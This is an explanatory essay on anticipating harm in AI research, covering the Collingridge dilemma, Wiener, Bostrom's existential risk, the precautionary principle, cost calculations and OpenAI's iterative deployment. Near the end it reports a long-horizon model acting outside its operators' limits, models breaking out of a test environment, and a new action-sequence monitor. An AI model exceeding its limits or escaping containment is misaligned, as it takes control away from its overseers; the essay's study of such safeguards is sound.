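# The case for anticipating harm in AI safety research

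## What it means to anticipate harm, and the parts of the argument

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, anticipating harm means looking for the damage a system could do before anyone deploys it, and acting on the findings. Many researchers think AI research should work this way because correction afterwards may come too late. Critics respond that the effects of a new technology are too uncertain to act on, or that talk of future dangers distracts from present ones.

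Most of the arguments come from two overlapping research communities. Researchers in AI safety mainly study severe risks from advanced systems, such as people losing control of a system whose goals differ from their own. Researchers in AI ethics mainly study how present systems harm people, for instance by discriminating or exposing private information. They have disagreed over priorities, but members of both groups argue for finding harms early.

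### Before and after deployment

Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applications, using its own hiring decisions from the past ten years. If its managers favoured men, the model may learn to do the same. Deleting the applicants' sex from the records does not solve this, because schools, hobbies and gaps in employment give the model much of the same information.

Under a proactive approach, the company looks for the bias before releasing the model. Testers write pairs of applications that differ only in details of this kind, compare the scores, and then retrain the model, narrow its use or abandon it. Under a reactive approach, the company releases the model and repairs it after harm is discovered, perhaps because rejected applicants complain or a journalist counts who gets interviews. The approaches differ in whether the company acts before or after deployment, which means making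 a system available for real use, inside or outside the company that built it. A ranking tool for the company's own recruiters is deployed on the day they start to rely on it.

The bias and its repair may be the same in both cases, but different people bear the burden of discovering the bias. Under the reactive approach, rejected applicants bear it. Few of them can tell that a model's preference kept them from getting an interview, so complaints may be slow to arrive. Proactive testing puts the burden on the company, which spends staff time and accepts delay, sometimes for a search that finds nothing.

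Most real practice falls between these two extremes. The testers in the example look for sex bias because people have already seen it elsewhere. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, reviewed the methods that companies and governments use to identify a technology's ethical problems early, and several of those methods start from past problems. In an impact analysis, assessors compare a planned product with a checklist of known issues. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Floridi and Strait imagine a company that trains software agents on the records of known malicious users and releases them on a new dating app in a closed test environment. Such tests depend on records of past cases, and Floridi and Strait warn that a team that relies too heavily on those cases can miss a new problem, particularly one that affects people whom earlier studies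 left out.

A reactive company can also prepare. It can keep logs, open a channel for complaints and decide in advance who may withdraw the product, or it can release the model to one office and watch what happens before releasing it more widely. An evaluation done before deployment is also not necessarily early. Katie Shilton observed, in work that Floridi and Strait cite, that design teams usually need a working prototype before they can evaluate anything. By then the team has already built some of its values into the product.

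### Predicting, exploring and preparing

People use the word "anticipation" for three activities, and each has its own standard of success.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Some of the methods in Floridi and Strait's review aim at a single prediction. Government planners have used one of these, the Delphi method, for about seventy years. A facilitator questions experts from several fields, who answer anonymously and may not confer. The facilitator looks for agreement and asks again in further rounds until a short list of likely outcomes remains. Prediction markets pool bets into one figure. Google and Microsoft have used them internally to forecast product launch dates, but Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to forecast the ethical effects of a technology.

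Exploration means setting out several things that could happen, without claiming that any one of them will. The philosopher Philip Brey's method, anticipatory technology ethics, works this way. An analyst studies the technology as a whole, then the products people might make from it, then how different groups might use those products. This last level separates intended uses, unintended uses and side effects. For the hiring model, the intended use is ranking applicants. An unintended use would be ranking existing staff for dismissal. A side effect might be that applicants begin to tailor their applications to the model, which would favour those who can pay for coaching. Events cannot refute a list like this as they can a forecast, but the list fails if it leaves out something important or becomes too long and general to act on. Floridi and Strait make the second criticism of ETICA, a European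 method for exploring several futures, because its recommendations tended towards broad principles, such as the advice that ethical issues depend on context.

The third activity is building the capacity to respond. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, argue that computer scientists tend to reduce anticipation to the first activity, and then either give it up as impossible or list some possible harms and do nothing about them. They trace the word to Latin roots for "before" and "capacity", and they reserve it for foresight joined to action. Their framework, P-FAGE, has four steps:

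1. In planning, a team decides whom to involve, where the system under study begins and ends, which kinds of harm to look for, what methods to use and how it will respond to what it finds.
2. In foresight, the team works out a wide range of possible effects.
3. In action and governance, it reduces the harms it has found, brings in others where a harm lies outside its control, and sets up procedures for harms that occur anyway. If the remaining risk is too high, it considers stopping.
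4. In evaluation, it examines how well the process worked.

Katzman and colleagues put planning first because it limits everything after it. In their hypothetical example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting for mental health appointments. A team that studies only the chatbot will look for bad answers, but one that also studies the clinics may notice that veterans could come to depend on the chatbot and stop seeing counsellors, or that officials could use the app's popularity to justify cutting in-person services. Testing the chatbot's answers would reveal neither problem. However, Katzman and colleagues assembled the framework from the literature of three older fields, and they offer no trial showing that teams that followed it prevented more harm than teams that did not.

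Katzman and colleagues want evaluators to judge the process and ignore the accuracy of the forecast, because good work can make a forecast false. If testers foresee that the hiring model will discriminate and fix it, the discrimination they predicted won't happen. This standard is reasonable, but it removes a check, since a team can follow every step carefully and still have worried about the wrong thing.

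The same difficulty affects claims about the past. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Seth Lazar observes that discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared. He gives much of the credit to the researchers, who showed early that careless use of such models would produce predictable bias, proposed remedies and argued against deploying systems that nobody could repair. His explanation is plausible, but the damage would also have fallen short of the fears if the fears had been exaggerated, and Lazar gives no measurement that distinguishes the two explanations.

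### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people face an information problem. They could still change the technology easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, they face a power problem because "control has become costly and slow", a phrase that *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from the book. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have reshaped its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see these problems, but whole economies depended on the car.

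The two problems have a common source. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and embed it in social and economic life. The same steps make the technology hard to change. A company can switch off the ranking model overnight while it still employs its recruiters, but not after it has dismissed them and rebuilt its procedures around the scores.

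Croy (1996) restates the dilemma as a formal argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, because early predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time people react.

Taken alone, the dilemma favours neither approach, because the power problem is a reason to act early and the information problem is a reason to doubt that early action will address the right harm. Collingridge gave up on prediction. He advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and called such decisions corrigible. In practice, as Genus and Stirling report, this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and distrusting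 projects with long lead times and high capital costs, among which he counted nuclear power and the US space shuttle. His remedy uses the early period to make later correction possible, so it belongs partly to both approaches.

Croy objects that this remedy still requires prediction, because being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. He seems right about comparisons, since it takes no forecast to see that a model with human recruiters in reserve is easier to withdraw than one without them, but Croy seems right about the budget. Croy also denies that the two halves of the dilemma cover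 every case. Most technologies fall somewhere between the extremes of ignorance and rigidity, and people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908. How much anyone can predict is therefore an empirical question that varies by technology. AI policy faces the same tension in the evidence dilemma, in which acting on thin evidence may be wasteful and waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act.

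### Technology assessment and anticipatory governance

This kind of work began outside AI research, with the foresight methods that governments and businesses have used since the 1950s, at first to plan economies and industries. Technology assessment, which developed alongside them, is the systematic attempt to foresee how introducing a technology will affect every area of life it is likely to touch. Floridi and Strait describe four forms of it. In the classical form, experts report to decision-makers on possible threats. The participatory form brings in the groups the technology will affect, and the argumentative form keeps a public debate going while development continues. Practitioners of the constructive form doubt that anyone can determine the effects in advance, so they involve citizens in the design from the start. The field has therefore moved, roughly, from forecasting by experts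 towards involving the public in guiding development.

Ethics became a separate subject in the field later. In 2006, Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment, a continuing dialogue with developers based on a checklist of nine concerns, including privacy, power and justice. They wanted repeated assessment because they distrusted one-off predictions. Floridi (2014) welcomed a report in which advisers to the European Commission named ethical foresight a priority, and thought it was one of the first times anyone had ranked it so high.

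Anticipatory governance took shape in the 2000s, largely around nanotechnology. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three components are foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means bringing social and ethical reflection into the work of scientists and engineers. Guston claims only that such efforts can help bend science towards humane ends, not that they solve the whole problem of governing it. Supporters of responsible innovation, a closely related movement in European research policy, likewise say that they explore possibilities and do not make predictions. Genus and Stirling complain that writers in this movement cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments, and that they neglect who is accountable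 to whom when an innovation goes wrong.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Twenty years before Collingridge's book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied both halves of the problem to machines that learn. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

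Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that a fast machine could finish its task before anyone grasped what it was doing, when criticism would be far too late to matter. People need timely information to intervene effectively. Wiener compared an operator without it to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because he gets no signals from them about the position of his body. He also described a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt, with far more bottles than he can sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

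Wiener concluded from this that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this reasoning to science as a whole, where a single researcher sees only a small part of a very long process, and argued that scientists must use their full imagination to examine where new powers may lead.

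Wiener's evidence was thin: a few game-playing programs and a number of fables, including the sorcerer's apprentice. But his argument about speed does not depend on the fables. It applies to any process that moves faster than the people supervising it, though it does not establish which AI systems fit that description. Friends in the field expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to make a forecast of his own. People who worry about advanced AI have since claimed him as a forerunner. On LessWrong, an online forum where such worries are discussed, the post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* compares passages from the article with the forum's own themes.

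### The argument in four premises

The case for a proactive approach to AI draws on all of this. In its general form it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. For some harms, correction that begins after the harm has appeared comes too late.
2. Developers and researchers can foresee such harms well enough to guide action.
3. Developers and researchers have duties to the people whom their systems affect, including people not yet born.
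4. Competition between developers will not supply enough precaution by itself.

Therefore developers, researchers and those who oversee them should look for such harms, and reduce them, beforehand.

To support the premise about late correction, its defenders have to show that a harm can spread, or become permanent, faster than people can notice it, find the cause and fix it. The hiring model is a weak example because a company can reopen its decisions and compensate some of the applicants. Lazar thinks anticipation is most worthwhile where a technology is advancing rapidly, research reaches mass use quickly, the best and worst outcomes lie far apart, and people can influence the outcome in advance. He concedes that the speed of adoption is in dispute. He notes that the search method behind Google took about five years to get from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users, whereas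 by 2010 new research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Both companies control their own websites. Hospitals and courts adopt new tools more slowly, which leaves more time to catch mistakes.

Foreseeing harm "well enough to guide action" does not require certainty, but warnings must be specific enough to change a design, a test or a release date, and right often enough to justify the effort. Brey (2017) surveys ethical approaches to emerging technology and identifies uncertainty about future products and uses as the field's main problem. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, goes further and uses the term "speculative ethics" for moral debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. The premises about lateness and foresight must also hold for the same harms. People best foresee harms with precedents, such as bias in hiring,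 which society has usually had some chance to correct. They have the shortest record to learn from when a harm would leave no second chance.

The premise about duties has a modest part and an ambitious one. The modest part is that people who build a system owe some care to those who, like the job applicants, bear its effects without having agreed to them. Its defenders must still explain how much of this duty falls on developers rather than on the customers who use the system or the state that permits it. Wiener accepted the duty himself. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) recounts that he wrote in his autobiography that he had decided to give up secrecy and tell everyone about the dangers of the new developments. The ambitious part extends the duty to people who do not yet exist, and needs an account of how they can have claims on anyone now. The argument doesn't need this part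 when the victims would be people alive today. The ambitious part matters most for harms that would fall mainly on later generations, above all human extinction.

Unlike the others, the premise about competition explains why developers need outside pressure to look for harms in advance. If it were false, they should still look, but their own interests would lead them to do so. Floridi and Strait observe that firms gain from deploying quickly, especially where the first to market takes most of the reward, while careful foresight requires time and openness. They doubt that any method can fully overcome this. Katzman and colleagues agree that market pressure discourages the necessary spending, and they propose that regulators hold a developer liable when its foresight process falls short. These arguments do not yet prove the premise. Its defenders must show that developers take less precaution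 than they owe to others, even though lawsuits, reputation and customers who want reliable products all encourage precaution.

The four premises do not establish which precaution to take. The argument also depends on the precaution doing less harm than it prevents. Whether it does varies with the measure, since a delay or a ban deprives people of whatever good the system would have done. Two people could accept every premise and still disagree about the hiring model. One might be content to test it for bias and release it with an appeals process, while the other might be convinced that no company should let software rank applicants at all.

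## Why waiting for harm may leave no time to correct it

Defenders of a proactive approach give three reasons why correction can come too late: some harms are permanent, some designs spread so widely that almost no one can practically change them, and mistakes usually cost more to repair the later the repair begins. These reasons justify different amounts of precaution, because a disaster that kills everyone is much worse than an expensive repair.

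### Harms that allow no second attempt

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. He calls genocide a terminal harm to one people because it destroys or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

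Bostrom argues that people shaped their habits and institutions by trial and error as they dealt with repeated epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents. Each time, enough people survived to do better afterwards. An existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, or leave survivors who could never regain what they had lost. He concludes that the reactive approach is unworkable for such risks, and that people must instead foresee new kinds of threat, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs. He also rejects waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger, since that demonstration might itself be an existential disaster.

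Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made risk is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and nobody could safely find out by exploding a bomb. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time because people have to act on the best estimate they have. The example supports his case for thinking ahead, but it also shows that people who do so will sometimes guard against a danger that never existed.

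Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose makers have given it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The bottle manufacturer in Wiener's fable made a similar mistake when he stated his purpose, but it led to bankruptcy, which people can endure.

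A system also needs to be more reliable when its failure could cause permanent harm. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. In many settings, engineers reach a level of reliability at which they can accept the remaining risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for existential risks, because people cannot tolerate even one failure. If the risk of disaster is the same every year, each extra nine makes the expected wait for it ten times longer. The chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 37% with a yearly risk of 1%, and about 90% with a yearly risk of 0.1%.

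People can sometimes learn from a harm even when its victim cannot recover. If a patient dies because a program recommended the wrong dose, the hospital can still withdraw the program before it kills someone else. Bostrom's rejection of trial and error applies in full only when the first disaster would leave no opportunity to correct the mistake. Even then, smaller events may be informative. He notes that small meteor impacts help people estimate the chance of one that would destroy the species, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. How much people can learn from minor AI failures about the catastrophic ones they fear therefore depends on how similar the two are.

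### Designs that people come to depend on

The power problem in the Collingridge dilemma is that a technology becomes hard to change once it is entrenched. Users learn how it works, firms build products on it, and engineers write other software to fit it. Anyone who then switches alone loses compatibility with everyone else.

Third-party cookies are an example. A cookie is a small record that a website leaves in a visitor's browser. Engineers designed cookies to make transactions such as online shopping easier, but data companies soon used them to follow people around the web. In Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022), John Hennessy, a computer scientist who then chaired Google's parent company, argues that researchers could have built in more protection if they had considered privacy before cookies became a universal standard.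 After that, anyone who proposed a stricter design had to contend with all the websites and advertisers that used the old one.

Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) describe in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* how Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system met the requirements of the IBM PC in the early 1980s, when each computer had one user and worked in isolation. People later connected their computers to networks, which exposed them to risks that MS-DOS was unsuited to handle.

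These cases show that entrenchment happens, but not how often, because they were chosen for turning out badly. A fair count would include popular designs that engineers later changed without much trouble. Entrenchment is also a matter of degree, and the main problem with starting late is the harm done before the correction. Microsoft eventually replaced MS-DOS, and governments took the lead out of petrol, though only after decades of pollution.

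Some AI systems are easier to correct than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model overnight for every user. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Even a company that can replace its model may hesitate if thousands of businesses have built services around it. Hennessy adds that people can use general-purpose models in many ways the developers never intended, so a developer may not know who depends on them.

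### The cost of late repair

Changing a system later can be expensive even if nobody depends on it yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise AI researchers to "build in safety early", and their main example is the Internet. Many of its early protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, were not designed for security, and the Internet remains much less secure than it could have been. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that adding safety features near the end of development costs more than including them earlier, and is sometimes infeasible. When it is infeasible, they write, developers have no choice but to deploy without the features. A developer could also decide not to deploy, but by then it has spent the money and has a strong reason to go ahead.

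They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The figure comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense. It may not apply to machine learning, because retraining a finished model is far easier than redesigning a finished aircraft.

The US National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) extends the point from products to research. Its expert committee took it as well known that designing a technology correctly from the start is much easier than fixing it later. By analogy, it argued that researchers can deal with unexpected consequences more easily if they think about them at the outset. The committee therefore recommended that projects include experts in ethics and social science, and consult the people affected, from the beginning. However, it admitted that there is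 little if any empirical data on whether these steps work.

Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which put the cost of correcting a software error after release at 30 times the cost of correcting it during design. They also quote a warning from a 1972 US Air Force report that there are no simple ways to make a system secure later unless its designers built security in from the start.

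The ratio of 30 to 1 compares the costs of correcting real errors. A team that looks for harms in advance also spends money on suspected faults that would never have caused trouble. If preventing a suspected fault costs 1 and repairing a real one after release costs 30, prevention saves money only if more than one suspicion in thirty is correct. Experienced engineers can probably do better than that with familiar security flaws, but nobody knows how often suspicions about new kinds of harm from AI are correct.

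Some early measures avoid this problem because they help against many faults. Bliss and colleagues give the example of a system that collects personal information only from users who opt in. The operator then holds less data, so thieves get less however they break in. But a business that wants to sell the data loses income.

### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to postpone protection. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against it. In a strong form, anyone who wants to introduce a risky technology must first prove that it is safe. For example, a regulator following the weak form could require some tests of a hiring model and then allow its release, while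 one following the strong form would keep the model off the market until the company proved that it doesn't discriminate against anyone.

Bostrom accepts only a weak version of the principle. In his view, its core is that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the danger later turns out not to have been real. He thinks stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

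The main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. If a regulator holds back a program that finds tumours on medical scans until its makers prove it safe, some patients may die of tumours that the program would have found. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a rule against creating any serious risk therefore forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself.

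Bostrom's own proposals illustrate the objection. He argues that if all persuasion fails to stop a country from developing a technology that could destroy humanity, other states may have to use force against it before it has attacked anyone. Such an attack could start a war. He also thinks it is desirable to develop superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help people manage other dangers, such as self-replicating machines that devour the biosphere. If he is right, delaying superintelligence would also be risky.

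Bostrom prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, though he offers this only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. He prefers it to maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He points out that nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so every action has extinction as its worst outcome. Under maximin, people should then do whatever they would most enjoy if the end were near.

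Sunstein has proposed a narrower principle for irreversible harm. When people expect to learn more about a danger, it can be worth paying extra now to keep the option of preventing it later. He compares this to buying a financial option, which has value because its owner can see what happens before deciding whether to use it. The principle does not justify unlimited spending, and it also applies to precautions themselves, because some are hard to reverse.

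### A calculation of whether to act or wait

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a harm that would cost 100. If the developer takes a precaution early, at a cost of 2, the harm would cost only 20. Acting now therefore has a total expected cost of 3, made up of a certain 2 for the precaution and an expected loss of 1 from the harm (5% of 20).

A developer who waits pays for the precaution only if the harm proves real. The expected cost of waiting depends on how well the precaution works when it is late:

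| Loss that remains after late action | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 |
| 58 | 3 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 |
| 90 | 3 | 0.05 × 92 = 4.6 |

Waiting is better as long as late action leaves a loss of less than 58. Let *c* be the price of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm, *E* the loss that remains after early action and *L* the loss that remains after late action. Acting now is then better when

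*p*(*L* − *E*) > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The left side is the expected loss avoided by acting early. The right side is the expected loss avoided by waiting, because a developer who waits never has to take the precaution if the harm doesn't occur. If late action leaves a loss of 90, acting now is better only when the probability of harm is above about 2.8%.

Suppose the harm is irreversible, so that late action achieves nothing. A developer who waits would not pay for late action and would expect to lose 5% of 100, or 5. Acting early would cost 1 plus the price of the precaution. The precaution is still worth buying at a price of 2, but not at any price above 4, even though the harm is permanent. Irreversibility increases the expected loss from waiting, but the decision also depends on the probability of harm and on the price and effectiveness of acting early.

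The developer may also have a third choice. Suppose it spends 0.5 now on monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down, so that late action would leave a loss of 30 instead of 90. The expected cost is then 0.5 plus 5% of 32, or 2.1, which is less than the cost of acting fully now or simply waiting. Both Collingridge and Sunstein recommend this kind of choice. It works only if warning signs appear before most of the damage is done.

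The calculation also works only with finite numbers. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough equation in which risk grows with the size of a hazard and shrinks with people's ability to cope. They reason that an existential disaster leaves no ability to cope, which makes the risk infinite. If the loss in the example were infinite, any precaution with the slightest chance of helping would be justified, whatever people had to give up for it. That would include contradictory precautions, such as delaying superintelligence because it is dangerous and hastening it because it could protect people from other dangers. Anyone choosing between the two would still have to estimate which is more likely to prevent the disaster.

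### Whether safety measures can make failure worse

The example assumes that precautions reduce the eventual loss. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe conditions under which precautions increase it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk, which would let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

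The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. If people provide safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails than if they don't.
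4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. For example, if a failure now would do 10 units of damage and the potential damage doubles every year, a measure that postpones the failure by three years raises the damage to 80. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that the conclusion is implausible and challenge readers to identify the false premise. Their argument does not count against sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, since these precautions don't make instruments or burglars more dangerous over time.

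People who reject the first premise hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. If it does, a serious failure may never become likely. For example, if the chance of one is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having one stays below 2%. But if the yearly chance never falls below some fixed level, however small, failure becomes almost certain in the long run. Cappelen and colleagues think there is such a level, because every safety measure depends on fallible programmers, regulators and switches. They add that safety, unlike destruction, requires precision, and that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, one bad period could be enough for disaster. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will ever be perfectly safe, but they do not show that a failure is certain within any period that matters to people deciding now.

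Another response is to limit the damage when failure comes, so that a more powerful system need not do more harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that such measures can cope with a very powerful system, and they warn that mitigation could make the date of failure less predictable. A less predictable date raises the expected damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year five would cause 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year two or year eight would cause 34 on average, although the average date is the same.

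They concede, however, that handles fixed to the cliff would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might climb higher and still come to less harm. Several of the engineering principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend seem to work like these handles. One is to give a system only the access its task requires. A system with limited access has fewer opportunities to cause an accident and does less damage if it causes one.

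Other critics object to judging a measure by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can escape, it is obviously right to save it, even though the first deadly attack will then be the much larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but reply that nobody can be so certain about AI, and that a small disaster might prompt protections that prevent a large one. They admit that weighing the two disasters is then complicated, which leaves the second premise in doubt whenever failures come in a series.

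They also consider the claim that a more serious first failure would teach people more. They reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, then by the same reasoning it is bad for every climb. This reply is weak because it treats the climbs as independent, while the critic argues that one fall changes how people prepare for later climbs. They argue more persuasively that institutions may apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI.

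Hendrycks and Mazeika had raised a related worry about safety research. Training a model to follow users' preferences, for example, can make it more capable as well as safer, and greater capability can help or harm safety. They advise researchers to measure both effects and to favour work that improves safety without adding much capability. This removes one way safety work could lead to a worse failure, but it does not fully answer the climbing argument, because a measure that adds no capability could still postpone failure while other researchers make systems more powerful.

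A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI Safety*, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that it overlooks the main measure some safety advocates want, which is to pause or halt development. A halt would stop AI from becoming more capable, so it would not make the first failure more severe. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. A temporary pause is less certain to help, because developers who resume with no better protection than before will have delayed the failure without making it smaller.

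## The case for learning from deployment

Many people who oppose early restrictions on AI also want to prevent harm. They think people learn most about a system's dangers by using it, and that rules based on forecasts will often target the wrong dangers. OpenAI therefore defends releasing AI systems in stages. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to make society more resilient to harm from any source. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and his co-authors want governments to have strong evidence before adopting rules that would be hard to undo.

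### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what people learn from each one to make the next safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, is an early statement of the reasoning. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. It observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience. It argued that deploying weaker systems first would let users discover problems while the stakes were fairly low and give governments time to write rules. People would also face fewer situations where they have only one chance to get things right.

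In this reasoning, OpenAI accepts much of Bostrom's argument that trial and error cannot protect people from an existential disaster, but argues that a developer can arrange many small trials so that no single one decides the outcome.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI added that laboratory testing is limited because testers cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a product. The company said it releases new systems to gradually larger groups and offers its strongest models through its own services, where it can watch for misuse and respond. ChatGPT's users flagged false answers, and OpenAI used these reports as a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. By OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but this figure does not separate the effect of the feedback from other differences between the models. OpenAI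 had also spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, so its policy was not purely reactive.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI tied iterative deployment to a belief that AI progresses continuously. On this view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers learn how to make each system safe from the one before, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had previously expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in one jump. In that case, weak systems would teach developers little about the strong one, and developers could only practise for it by treating present systems with more caution than those systems seem to need.

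OpenAI's example of the older view was GPT-2, a language model it initially declined to release in full in 2019 because people might use it maliciously. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the company had already released GPT-2 gradually, and that many safety experts appreciated its caution given what people knew at the time. Fortune (2025) reported his larger complaint that the new account inclined the company to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

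OpenAI's statement does not go that far. The company also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise and that it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. But Brundage seems right about GPT-2, which shows that a developer can release a system in steps and be cautious at each one.

Iterative deployment suits only some kinds of harm. The harm must develop slowly enough for the developer to notice it and step in, and each new system must be similar enough to the last that even a bad surprise would be tolerable. The developer must also be able to withdraw the system, which it cannot do once others have copied the weights, and people must be able to recover from any harm already done. OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that it would significantly change its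 plans if that happened.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that OpenAI thought supported learning from deployment. The company had tried out a model built to work alone for very long periods, in limited and monitored internal use. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since a sequence can be unacceptable even when each action in it looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

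The case supports the claim that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Its lessons came from restricted use by staff, a more cautious method than most people associate with "deployment". Even so, the model acted outside its operators' limits before anyone corrected it. OpenAI conceded that the failures tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. After its models broke out of a test environment that same month, it slowed its releases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that a certain kind of training run on its most advanced models should require structured safety documentation to continue. Under its *Preparedness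 Framework*, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. These rules make sense only if a system can do serious harm before deployment, when there is nothing yet to learn from its use.

### Resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It distinguishes inventing a method, such as language models, from building products with it and from the spread of those products, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise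 the work.

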